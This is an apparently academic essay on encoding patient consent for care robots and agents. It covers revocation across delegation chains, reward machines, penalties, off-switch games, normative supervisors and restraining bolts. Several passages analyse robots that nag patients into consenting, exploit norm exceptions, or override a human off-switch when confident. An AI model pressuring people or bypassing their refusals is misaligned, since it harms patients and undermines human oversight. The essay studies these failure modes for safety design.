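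Withdrawing consent doesn't make an already completed act wrong. If a robot gave a patient a tablet with their consent and the patient changes their mind ten minutes later, the robot did not act wrongly by giving it. The best protection is therefore to ask immediately before the irreversible step. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that compensating for an earlier action is a separate task that needs its own authorisation. For example, a patient who tells a robot to stop rearranging their room hasn't asked it to put everything back.

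Information poses a different problem, because others can keep using it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address and then fails to get a reservation. The restaurant still has the address even if the user cancels the task. *Delegation Rights* proposes that withdrawal should stop pending actions, invalidate the agent's credentials and, where applicable, trigger duties to delete data or limit how long anyone keeps it.

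Deleting data helps least with conclusions already drawn from it. A robot might learn from months of recordings that a patient tends to fall at night. If the operator deletes only the recordings, the robot still has that conclusion. The patient might want the robot to forget it or to stay alert, so the operator should ask. The photo model treats storing biometric data as an action on the photo, but later use of the stored data doesn't involve the photo, so a designer would also have to list the biometric data as a separate resource over which the user has rights.

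A patient may also say "stop" when the robot's microphone has failed. Apeiron and colleagues require withdrawal to be a behavioural act so that one party can't change the consent without the other knowing. In their model, a stated withdrawal becomes part of the system's state, which the monitor can read, but a real robot can detect it only through its sensors. If the robot carries on, it acts without consent, although the fault may lie more with whoever maintains the microphone than with the robot's programming.

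Missing a patient's refusal is more dangerous than missing their consent, because the robot then touches someone who has refused instead of only failing to help. Computer systems limit similar risks with leases, which are permissions that expire unless somebody renews them. With a ten-minute lease, a robot that missed a withdrawal would start no new action under the old consent after ten minutes. This is a practical reason to renew consent, even for those who think consent lasts until withdrawn. The renewal has to come from the patient, since an automatic signal from the operator's server would show only that the server was running.

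### When a permitted agent delegates to another

Because consent covers particular people, consent given to one agent doesn't automatically extend to the agents it enlists. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints, from scoped conditional delegation, in which it receives limited authority on stated conditions. An agent with limited authority should pass on no more than it has. But limiting the authority passed on isn't enough for acts on a person's body, because a patient may accept help from one robot but not another. Haklidir's proposed consent record therefore forbids delegation unless the person has explicitly allowed it.

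Haklidir illustrates how consent can degrade along a chain. A patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse passes medication delivery to a pharmacy robot, which passes the job of giving the medicine to a bedside robot. The bedside robot doesn't know what the patient said or in what context. Haklidir proposes a risk score, with every term between 0 and 1, to decide when a robot should ask again:

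$$\Gamma = \alpha\, IR + \beta\, \Delta t + \gamma D + \lambda A$$

IR measures how irreversible the action is, Δt the time since consent, D the length of the chain and A the ambiguity of the original words. The weights sum to 1. In the worked example, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the terms are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3. The score is 0.495, above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks the patient. Moving a pillow would score 0.215, so the robot would go ahead.

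The score makes sense for deciding when to double-check, but it can't replace checking what the patient permitted. Haklidir's framework separately flags that medication wasn't among the authorised actions. If the robot had arrived immediately after the patient agreed, Δt would be 0 and the score would be 0.42, below the threshold, even though the patient still hadn't authorised the medicine. An action outside the consent should trigger a request whatever its score.

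Software agents already accept terms from one another. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record in which the calling agent must respond to every clause of the other agent's policy. If the calling agent disputes a clause, the other agent blocks only the services that the clause governs. The calling agent must consent again when the policy changes, when it starts acting for a different person, or when its own model, tools or instructions change. Kadaboina includes the last condition because the system that acts may no longer be the one that understood the terms. Similarly, a patient could say that a care robot may no longer be the system they consented to after a major software update. However, the record shows only that an agent accepted terms on somebody's behalf, and that person may never have seen them.

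Withdrawal of consent has to reach every agent in the same chain. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that another agent may carry on because it assumes consent still holds. Existing tools help only partly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes A2A, a widely used standard for communication between agents, as covering authentication and broad permissions but not authority for particular operations.

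Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study which agents should lose authority when somebody withdraws one delegation. Suppose agents A and B have each authorised agent C, and C has authorised D. If A withdraws, C can still act on B's authority, so neither C nor D should stop. A simple system that cuts off everyone downstream of the withdrawal would stop both. Liu and colleagues instead compute

$$\text{reach}(G)\setminus\text{reach}(G\setminus\{e\})$$

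where G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn one and reach means every agent with an unbroken path from an original source of authority. The result is the set of agents whose every path used e. In 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, this rule kept working all 320 shared agents that the simple system would have wrongly cut off. Withdrawals that arrive together need a joint calculation. If A and B both withdraw, C loses its authority, but a system that considered each withdrawal alone would find that C still had another path and stop nobody.

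The rule holds only where any one source of authority is enough, as Liu and colleagues state. With consent, one source is often not enough. A bedside robot may need both the care home's authorisation and the patient's consent, and both must remain in place for it to continue. If the patient withdraws, the care home's authorisation still stands, so a system that treated the two as alternatives would wrongly let the robot continue.

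Work that agents started may still be under way after the right agents have lost their authority. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the agent's program has exited. A message already in a queue can still make a remote worker complete the action. Their protocol stops new authority from being issued, then installs a "fence" at each place where an action could take effect, to block anything relying on the old authority. It also accounts for messages in transit. In their tests, two runs that only sent a cancellation and one that only withdrew authority still let a scheduled action through. Runs with fences blocked the action. If evidence is missing, the protocol returns "indeterminate" and never treats silence as proof that work has stopped.

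Zhu and Wang's guarantee covers registered software systems but not physical movement. Haklidir's framework doesn't yet handle withdrawal, and Haklidir says that passing a stop signal through a chain of robots quickly enough is an open engineering problem. A patient can usually say stop only to the robot in front of them, so that robot should be able to stop safely by itself, whichever agent sent it, and tell the other robots afterwards.

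## Why a reward on the current state misses standing consent

Standing consent depends on what the patient last said, which may have been hours ago. A Markov reward doesn't depend on earlier history, so it can track standing consent only if the state contains some record of what the patient said. Kasenberg and colleagues built a small model of the caregiving robot to show what goes wrong without that record.

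### The model and its norm

Time in the model passes in steps. Three propositions, each true or false, describe the situation at each step:

- careGiven: the robot gave care at the previous step.
- consentGiven: the patient is saying yes to care now.
- consentWithdrawn: the patient is saying stop now.

The patient can't say yes and stop at once, so the signal has three values (yes, stop or silence). Combined with the two values of careGiven, that makes six states. The robot has two actions, care and nocare. At every step, the patient says yes with probability 0.1, says stop with probability 0.1, and is silent with probability 0.8. The patient never changes their mind without saying so. The robot should therefore give care exactly when the patient has said yes and has not said stop since, but none of the six states records what the patient said at earlier steps.

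To write this norm down, Kasenberg and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. For any statements p and q:

- X p ("next") means that p is true at the next step.
- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until") means that q becomes true at some point and p is true until then.

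The norm is the following formula, in which → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$G\big((\text{consentGiven}\rightarrow((X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentWithdrawn}))$$
$$\land\;(\text{consentWithdrawn}\rightarrow((\lnot X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentGiven}))\big)$$

The formula means that, at every step, if the patient says yes, the robot gives care until the patient says stop, and if the patient says stop, the robot gives no care until the patient says yes. The formula needs X because careGiven becomes true one step after the robot gives care.

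The formula differs slightly from the rule in English in two ways. Before the patient has said anything, neither half of the formula applies, so it allows care that the English rule forbids. A designer would have to add a default rule for that period. The formula's "until" also requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If a patient said yes and was happy with the care for the rest of their life, the formula would count as broken however well the robot behaved. This makes no difference in the model, where the patient is certain to say stop eventually. For real patients, a designer could use a weaker "until" that lets the care continue indefinitely.

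### The experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials. In each trial, a planner that followed the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. An inverse reinforcement learning program inferred a reward function from them and computed a policy, which then controlled the robot for another 30 runs of 30 steps. The program treated each state as its own feature, so it could assign one reward value to each of the six states.

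In every trial, the robot acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to missing memory, because the best policy for a Markov reward needs only the current state, which doesn't contain the last signal. They focus on the original algorithms from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), but think their argument applies generally.

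### What caused the errors

Kasenberg and colleagues don't analyse the errors further, but their model is simple enough that the errors can be analysed by hand. This analysis suggests that missing memory did not cause the robot to fail in this experiment.

The robot's action affects only one thing, the value of careGiven at the next step. The patient's next signal is random and doesn't depend on the current state. So the next state depends on the action and on chance, but not on the current state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, shows what follows when each state has a single reward. The robot collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so that reward drops out of the comparison. The best action is the one with the highest expected value for the next state:

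$$\arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

Here V(s′) is the discounted reward the robot can expect from s′ onwards. In this model the sum is the same in all six states, so the same action is best in all of them. Unless the two actions are equally good, the robot either always gives care or never does. It would even ignore a patient who was saying "stop" at that moment. A lack of memory can't explain this, because the word "stop" is part of the current state.

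The reported range fits this explanation. Suppose each run starts in silence and the robot should hold back until it hears a yes. Over 30 steps, a robot that never gives care is wrong about 42% of the time on average, and one that always gives care is wrong about 58% of the time. Error rates in individual trials would vary by chance around these averages with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so the most extreme of 500 trials would come close to 30% and 70%.

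The result changes if the reward can depend on both the state and the action, as the definition of a Markov reward allows. A robot can obey the norm at every step by giving care when the patient says yes, withholding care when the patient says stop, and repeating its last action when the patient is silent. It needs only the current state to do this, because careGiven records its last action. If the robot has behaved correctly so far, that action matches the patient's last signal, so repeating it is correct.

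A Markov reward can teach this policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Here a designer could give 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for the other. Kasenberg and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the norm requires information missing from their six states. Their demonstrations also followed the policy, since a planner that obeys the norm repeats itself whenever the patient is silent. A learner that could assign a reward to each state-action pair might have learned the policy from the same data.

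However, careGiven is a fragile substitute for memory, because it records what the robot did and not what the patient said. If the robot slips and gives care by mistake while the patient is silent, it will repeat the mistake until the next signal. A signal arrives with probability 0.2 per step, so one slip causes 1/0.2 = 5 wrong steps on average, including the slip. A robot that slipped on 1% of steps would be wrong on nearly 5% of them. The rule also fails after some correct actions, such as catching a falling patient who had earlier said stop, because the robot would then keep giving care.

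The reward makes this worse. After a slip, the robot earns 1 for repeating its mistake and 0 for correcting it, because the reward can't depend on what the patient last said. Skalse and Abate point out that training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly. This reward ranks a robot that corrects itself below one that doesn't.

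Without careGiven, the robot does fail for lack of memory. It has only three states: yes, stop and silence. It can respond correctly to a signal, but the patient is silent on 80% of steps. On those steps, the last signal is equally likely to have been yes or stop, so whatever the robot does will be wrong half the time. In the long run, any policy on the current state, including a random one, is therefore wrong on at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of steps.

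That figure depends on yes and stop being equally common. Suppose the patient said yes with probability 0.18 and stop with probability 0.02 on each step. A robot that gave care when the patient was silent would be wrong on only 8% of steps, but each time it would be giving care to someone who had withdrawn consent. A robot that held back when the patient was silent would never do that, but it would give care only while the patient was saying yes.

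Arnold and colleagues had earlier described a case in which nothing in the current state can substitute for memory. It works like a corridor between two rooms, A and B. A robot that enters from A must go on to B, and one that enters from B must go on to A. If the robot knows only that it is in the corridor, it can't tell which way to go. A robot that tosses a coin will fail half the time, which Arnold and colleagues say is true of any policy based only on the current state. But a robot that always turns towards B will do worse, because it will keep coming out of B and turning straight back, breaking the norm on every crossing after the first.

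### Permissions that no Markov reward can express

Even when some policies that depend only on the current state obey a norm, a Markov reward may not be able to pick out exactly those policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which picks one action in each state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected discounted reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that for some sets no such reward exists.

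Suppose a patient tells a robot, "You may take the lamp or the chair, but not both." The lamp is in the bedroom and the chair is in the living room. The robot will visit both rooms, and its state includes only which room it is in. Let x be the discounted reward the robot gains by taking the lamp instead of leaving it, and let y be the same for the chair.

| Policy | Does the patient accept it? | Reward compared with taking neither |
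|---|---|---|
| Take neither | Yes | 0 |
| Take only the lamp | Yes | x |
| Take only the chair | Yes | y |
| Take both | No | x + y |

For the three acceptable policies to earn the same reward, x and y must both be 0. But then taking both items also earns 0, the same as the acceptable policies. The reward for taking the chair can't depend on whether the robot has already taken the lamp, because the state doesn't record that.

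In general, if two policies are both optimal, then so is any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Skalse and Abate's exact condition is that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a list of allowed actions, with a separate list for each state. "Either one, but not both" doesn't have that form, and neither does "always move in the same direction", an example from Abel and colleagues in which the robot may choose any direction but has to stick to it.

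Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as they all earn more than the unacceptable ones. A designer could meet it by setting x and y to −1. Taking neither item would then earn 0, taking one −1 and taking both −2. But a robot that maximised this reward would never take anything, so the patient's permission would have no effect. If the patient had asked the robot to take exactly one item, no values of x and y would meet even the looser standard. Taking either item alone would have to earn more than taking neither, so x and y would both be positive, and taking both would earn the most.

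Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found sets that no reward could express. Sets of dissimilar policies were less likely to be expressible. Given an environment and a set of policies, their algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. A designer could use it to check a permission before training, but would need to know the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both, so a reward designed for one patient's home might fail in another's.

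Using several rewards at once helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that a reward with several dimensions can characterise every non-degenerate set of such policies. In the lamp example, a designer could use a separate dimension to count the items taken and limit that count to one. This works for policies that don't involve chance. But if the limit applied only to the average count, a robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to take each item would satisfy it and still take both a quarter of the time.

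These results concern rewards defined on a fixed set of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also notes that the restrictions in Abel and colleagues' work apply to rewards that are Markov on the same state space. If the robot's state recorded whether it had taken the lamp, a designer could penalise taking the chair afterwards.

### Adding consent to the state

If the state records whether consent currently stands, an ordinary Markov reward can express a norm about consent. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but argue that neither a robot learning an unfamiliar norm nor its designers will know in advance what to record. They consider three ways around the problem.

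One option is for designers to foresee and record every morally relevant fact about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that knowing which facts matter to an unknown norm is virtually the same as knowing the norm. This seems too strong for consent, because designers already know that what the patient said matters, and they can record it without knowing whether this patient expects the robot to ask again after a nap. The reply is more convincing for unusual conditions. A designer is unlikely to have the robot record whether the patient's daughter has visited that day until somebody says it matters.

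Another option is to make the robot's whole history its state. With three possible signals per step, a 30-step run has more than 200 trillion possible sequences of signals. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that such a robot would never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't apply what it had learned in one state to another. Arnold and colleagues add that grouping morally similar histories would help, but that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't provide a way to do it. Keeping only recent history is more practical, but a robot that remembered the last ten steps of the model would find only silence in them about 11% of the time, and would then have to guess.

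The remaining option is a learner that works out for itself what to record. Kasenberg and colleagues say norm inference already does this. When a temporal-logic formula is translated into a finite-state machine, the machine stores exactly as much history as the formula needs. They concede that other methods could also learn what to remember, such as recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They say it would be harder to inspect what those networks had stored, but also concede that norm inference would take a long time to find the consent norm in practice.

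Their disagreement with supporters of reward learning is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both approaches can represent standing consent if the learner has the right memory, and both need a way to detect a yes or a stop. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) had described the same choice two decades earlier in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They noted that a rich enough state can encode the relevant history, but such states are often difficult to "hand craft". Their algorithm takes rewards written in temporal logic and automatically builds an equivalent problem with a Markov reward.

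### A reward machine for consent

A reward machine is a convenient way to supply the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite-state machine that follows events in the environment and sets the reward accordingly. It consists of:

- a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting node (some may be terminal nodes, where the task ends);
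- a rule for which node comes next, given the current node and the events that have just occurred;
- a reward function for each node.

A separate labelling function picks out the relevant events in each step, such as the patient saying stop. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office. It earns nothing for reaching the office without the coffee. Picking up the coffee moves the reward machine to a second node, where reaching the office earns a reward. The reward for the same step into the office therefore depends on what the robot did earlier.

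Standing consent can be drawn as two circles, labelled "no consent" and "consent", with an arrow from each to the other. The machine starts at "no consent". It moves to "consent" when the patient says yes and moves back when the patient says stop. Silence, or a repeat of the last signal, leaves it where it is. At "consent", the robot gets a reward of 1 for giving care and 0 for holding back. At "no consent", the rewards are reversed. The choice of starting circle also sets the default rule that the temporal-logic formula lacked.

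The labelling function should read the signal in the state the robot has just entered, so that the machine updates before the robot chooses its next action. If it read the previous state instead, the robot would earn a reward for one more step of care after the patient said stop.

Because the node depends only on what the patient says, a slip now lasts one step instead of five on average. At the next step, the machine rewards the correct action whatever the robot has just done. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that such a reward is Markov in the combination of state and node, though not in the environment's states alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that this lets designers use standard learning algorithms. But the robot has to be able to see the node. If developers used the machine only to calculate rewards during training and the robot couldn't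 see the node, a robot with no record of its last action would still be wrong on at least 40% of steps.

This machine makes care obligatory once the patient consents, as the original norm does. To make care permitted but not obligatory, a designer could give both actions the same reward at "consent" and penalise care only at "no consent".

Reward machines can represent many of the terms that patients set. Consent that lapses after ten steps needs ten nodes to count them down, plus one for "no consent". A limit of three washes a week needs nodes that count to three. But a reward machine has a finite number of nodes, so it can't keep a count that has no upper limit. The number of nodes can also grow quickly. A single machine that tracked ten permissions, each of which the patient could give or withdraw independently, would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes. Designers who know the terms can avoid this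 by writing a two-node machine for each permission. If they don't know the terms, the robot has to learn both the nodes and the rewards from demonstrations.

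## What memory does not fix: trade-offs and influence

With a reward machine whose current node it can see, the robot can always tell whether it has consent. But it still chooses whatever earns the most reward, so it may act without consent when doing so earns more, or keep trying to influence the patient until they say yes.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a wash and loses 8 for washing someone without consent. Washing a patient who has refused then earns it 2 points and leaving them alone earns 0, so the robot washes them. A penalty of 20 would prevent that wash, but not a wash worth 25. Alcaraz advises against putting violations into the reward as penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, one may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either. A robot facing a reward of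 −5 would gain by breaking a norm, because its reward would rise to zero, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

Researchers have seen this trade-off in the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. After swallowing a power pellet, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Knoks and Slavkovik describe an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, who trained one policy to score points and another on demonstrations of leaving ghosts alone. A third component chose between the two policies at each moment. Depending on how the researchers set the balance, Pac-Man either ate no ghosts or scored more points.

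A very high penalty causes trouble when the robot isn't sure whether it has consent. Let b be the reward for the wash, c the penalty, and p the probability that the patient has consented. Washing pays if b − (1 − p)c is above zero, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{b}{c}$$

The table shows how sure the robot must be that it has consent before it gives an ordinary wash, worth 10, or one worth 150 because it completes the ward's schedule.

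| Penalty | Ordinary wash (b = 10) | Schedule-completing wash (b = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Washes regardless | Washes regardless |
| 100 | 90% | Washes regardless |
| 200 | 95% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 85% |

With a penalty of 1,000, a robot that was 97% sure it had heard a yes would not wash the patient. With a penalty of 200, it would give that patient an ordinary wash, but it would also wash someone who had probably refused in order to complete the ward's schedule. The patient's right to refuse is the same in both columns, yet the robot requires much less evidence of consent when it has more to gain. Asking again may settle the matter, but this is less reliable if a stroke has slurred the patient's speech.

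Discounting also weakens penalties that arrive late. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 that is twenty steps away counts for about 122. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks that are certain to end, so that a distant violation counts in full.

### The robot gains from changing the answer

Now suppose the robot never acts without standing consent. It earns 1 for each step of care it gives while consent stands, and nothing otherwise. As in the caregiving-robot model, the patient says yes with probability 0.1 per step and stop with probability 0.1. If g is the probability of a grant and w the probability of withdrawal, the long-run share of time for which consent stands is

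$$\frac{g}{g+w}$$

This comes to 50%. If the robot can raise g to 0.3 by pressing the patient, for example by repeating the request or refusing to leave the bedside, consent stands for 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time. The robot then earns 50% more, even though it never gives care before the patient says yes. If it also made stopping awkward, so that w fell to 0.05, consent would stand for about 86% of the time.

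Coercion can make consent invalid, but the reward machine responds to the word "yes", not to what produced it. The robot can learn to nag without any concept of pressure, by finding through trial and error that some actions tend to come before a yes. Warming the water or explaining the wash properly might also raise g to 0.3, and this reward would not distinguish those improvements from nagging.

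*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies the general problem by replacing the single reward function of a Markov decision process with a family, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same step may be good under one version of the person's values and bad under another. A patient might object to being coaxed at breakfast and be glad of it by lunch, and a designer would have to decide which judgment counts. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence. It also compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

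However, the robot can benefit even if the patient's values don't change. A patient who still dislikes being washed may say yes just to end the conversation. Better tracking of the patient's values would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't remove the robot's incentive to cause it.

### Deferring to someone who can say no

Related research examines when a machine would let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

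Suppose the robot estimates that a wash has a 60% chance of benefiting the patient by 10 and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the patient always allows a good wash and stops a bad one, waiting for their decision is worth 6 on average. The robot defers because the patient's answer is informative.

The advantage shrinks if the patient makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act at once when e is above 40%. A robot that was 95% sure the wash would help would stop waiting once e passed 5%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that this choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI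 off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human with limited rationality who sends the AI messages about their preferences. They again find that the AI must be uncertain about the human's utility to leave the switch alone.

Uncertainty about the benefit is a poor basis for respecting consent, because a patient's refusal counts no matter how sure the robot is that the wash would help. In the game, a robot that was certain of the benefit would have no reason to ask, and it would override a patient whose judgment it thought poor. The robot in the original game can bypass the human's decision but cannot otherwise influence it. If it could persuade the patient, it might gain by doing so whenever it trusted its own judgment more than theirs.

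*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with many states, in which the AI repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty. Designers could therefore make a confident robot defer, but only if they set the rewards correctly, so they would again face the problem of choosing the right values.

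### Constraints and strict priority

A hard constraint removes forbidden actions before the robot compares rewards. If the robot may wash only with consent, no benefit is large enough to justify a wash without it. When consent is uncertain, the designer still has to choose how sure the robot must be, but can set the same threshold, such as 98%, for every wash, regardless of its benefit. This fixes the main fault of the penalty, but it doesn't stop the robot from influencing whether people consent. If the robot can get reward only with consent, it has every reason to obtain consent. The robot in the earlier example already obeyed such a constraint, and pressing for consent still raised its reward by half.

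Strict priority is more flexible because it still ranks the options when all of them break a norm. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, estimates the expected reward and expected violations of each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, a driverless taxi can stop illegally on the road for an expected reward of 100, speed for 80, drive at the limit for 60 or drive slowly for 40. The system discards the two illegal options and chooses to drive at the limit.

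This rule gives odd results when applied literally to uncertain consent. If the only norm is "don't wash without consent", not washing never violates it, so the robot won't wash anyone if there is even a 0.1% chance that it misheard. If withholding care from a consenting patient is an equally serious violation, as the caregiving robot's norm suggests, the robot minimises violations by washing whenever consent is more likely than not, even at 51%. The designer can weight one violation more heavily than the other, but then has to decide how many violations of one norm are as bad as one violation of the other.

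Alcaraz also offers a version that keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set tolerance of the minimum. Tiny risks would then not prevent the robot from acting. The robot could also accept small risks in exchange for more reward, though the tolerance limits how much extra risk it can accept in any one decision. A robot that accepted a 1% risk at each daily wash could wash someone without consent three or four times a year.

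Some researchers think norms should sometimes give way. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose that a robot break a moderate prohibition to obey a strong prescription, as when someone lies to save a life. They would treat efficiency as another norm, perhaps a mild one, and add a threshold below which the robot must consult a supervisor before making any trade-off. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a fixed ranking of values can't capture cases where their relative importance changes with the situation. For consent, a designer can address much of this concern by writing exceptions, such as one for a choking patient, without letting the punctuality of a wash count against a refusal.

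### Supervisors and restraining bolts

A designer can also leave the learner unchanged and add a separate program that restricts its actions. Neufeld (2023) built such a program, called a normative supervisor, in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into a logic that allows exceptions. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply, and the learner may choose only from those. If none complies, the supervisor selects the actions that break the fewest norms.

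Neufeld tested the supervisor on a "vegan" Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts. In a small maze, Pac-Man ate none in 1,000 games, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from about 442 to 25. In the full-sized maze, two trained agents still won over 90% of their games and ate an average of 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game. Neufeld examined the logs and found that Pac-Man had eaten ghosts only when it was trapped and every available move broke the norm, so it never broke the norm for points when it could have complied.

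The supervisor judges each move on its own, however, so it can allow a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Alcaraz criticises this kind of filter for that reason. For example, a care robot could legally start to lift a frail patient onto a narrow ledge, where it could neither continue nor safely let go if the patient said stop. Timing caused another failure in Neufeld's tests. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the ghost moved onto a power pellet together. The game made the ghost edible only after Pac-Man had moved, so the move passed the check and Pac-Man ate the ghost. Similarly, a patient might withdraw consent just after the supervisor approved a touch.

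To deal with later consequences, Neufeld also trained agents with a second objective that penalizes violations, and concluded that training and filtering work best together. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that the supervisor's task is much simpler during training, because it checks for only one conclusion instead of working out every permitted action.

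A restraining bolt, named after a device in science fiction, changes the learner's rewards but doesn't block its actions. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) gives the learner and the authority separate descriptions of the same world. A care robot might learn from the positions of the bed and the patient's limbs, while its bolt tracks what the patient has said. The authority writes its requirements in temporal logic, and the robot learns to meet them as far as it can. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the idea to social and legal norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance.

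An agent could still accept those penalties in exchange for a larger reward, and designers had to tune them by trial and error. According to an account on Robohub, the method couldn't guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore made each norm a separate objective. An algorithm now sets the weights, designers can rank the norms, and the new method has formal guarantees on minimising violations.

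Supervisors and bolts can restrict pressure on the patient only if somebody has written a norm against it. Bolts have an advantage here because temporal logic can describe a pattern of requests over time. Each request for consent is harmless on its own, but a bolt could penalise a third request within an hour of a refusal. A supervisor that used only the current state could not detect the repetition unless the state recorded it.

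### Agents that create their own exceptions

Alcaraz's experiments produced a close parallel to extracting consent. The simulated taxi had to collect a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally. After two million training steps, it committed no violations and scored 77 of a possible 79 points. It also learned to obey when a person switched the speed limit back on despite an exception, which resembles respecting the withdrawal of consent. In a variant where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening, when an exception for late taxis allowed it to speed, and scored the maximum of 140.5 without a violation.

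Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent follows the letter of a norm but uses an exception to defeat its purpose. Consent is an exception to the norm against touching people, so a robot that nags a patient into saying yes does something similar. Neither a constraint nor a strict priority prevents this, because the robot never violates the norm.

The proposed remedy holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises reward. Alcaraz tested this on six small, deterministic cases, such as a tram that dawdles at a stop so that it is allowed to speed later. An agent that maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and one using the basic remedy did so in four. A version that also preferred fully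 compliant routes to a goal got five right. The last version, which excused exceptions that arose while the agent pursued another legitimate goal, got all six. Alcaraz defined norm avoidance and decided which behaviour was correct, so the perfect score mainly shows that the method implements the definition.

The definition is too broad for consent. Pressing a patient makes a yes more likely, so the robot would be responsible for the resulting exception and would gain nothing by using it. But asking politely once also makes a yes more likely than staying silent does, so the robot could ask for consent but would have to avoid acting on the answer. Designers would need to specify which ways of seeking consent are acceptable. Alcaraz also notes that the method doesn't cover agents that create exceptions for one another, as when one robot wears the patient down and another does the washing.

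### The case for keeping rewards

A defender of rewards can answer the first objection by setting the penalty high enough. If the robot can earn between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.9, its total discounted reward from any point onwards is at most 10. If it can always leave the patient alone, an immediate penalty above 10 makes a known violation worse than doing so. Penalties fail to deter known violations only when designers set them without working out what the robot could gain. Designers could also use separate, ranked rewards. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to give agents a provable incentive to follow an ordered set of values. As for timidity, designers must decide how sure of consent the robot has to be before it acts, whichever design they use.

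This reply mostly works when designers know the limits of the task. A constraint still has an advantage, because its standard of evidence stays the same when somebody adds a more valuable task, whereas designers would have to recalculate the penalty.

The defender has a stronger answer on influence. The reward machine for standing consent gave a reward of 1 for care when the patient had consented and 1 for holding back when they hadn't. A robot that behaves correctly therefore receives 1 at every step whatever the patient says, so it gains nothing by pressing them. A constraint alone can't achieve this, because it leaves the rewards for care unchanged.

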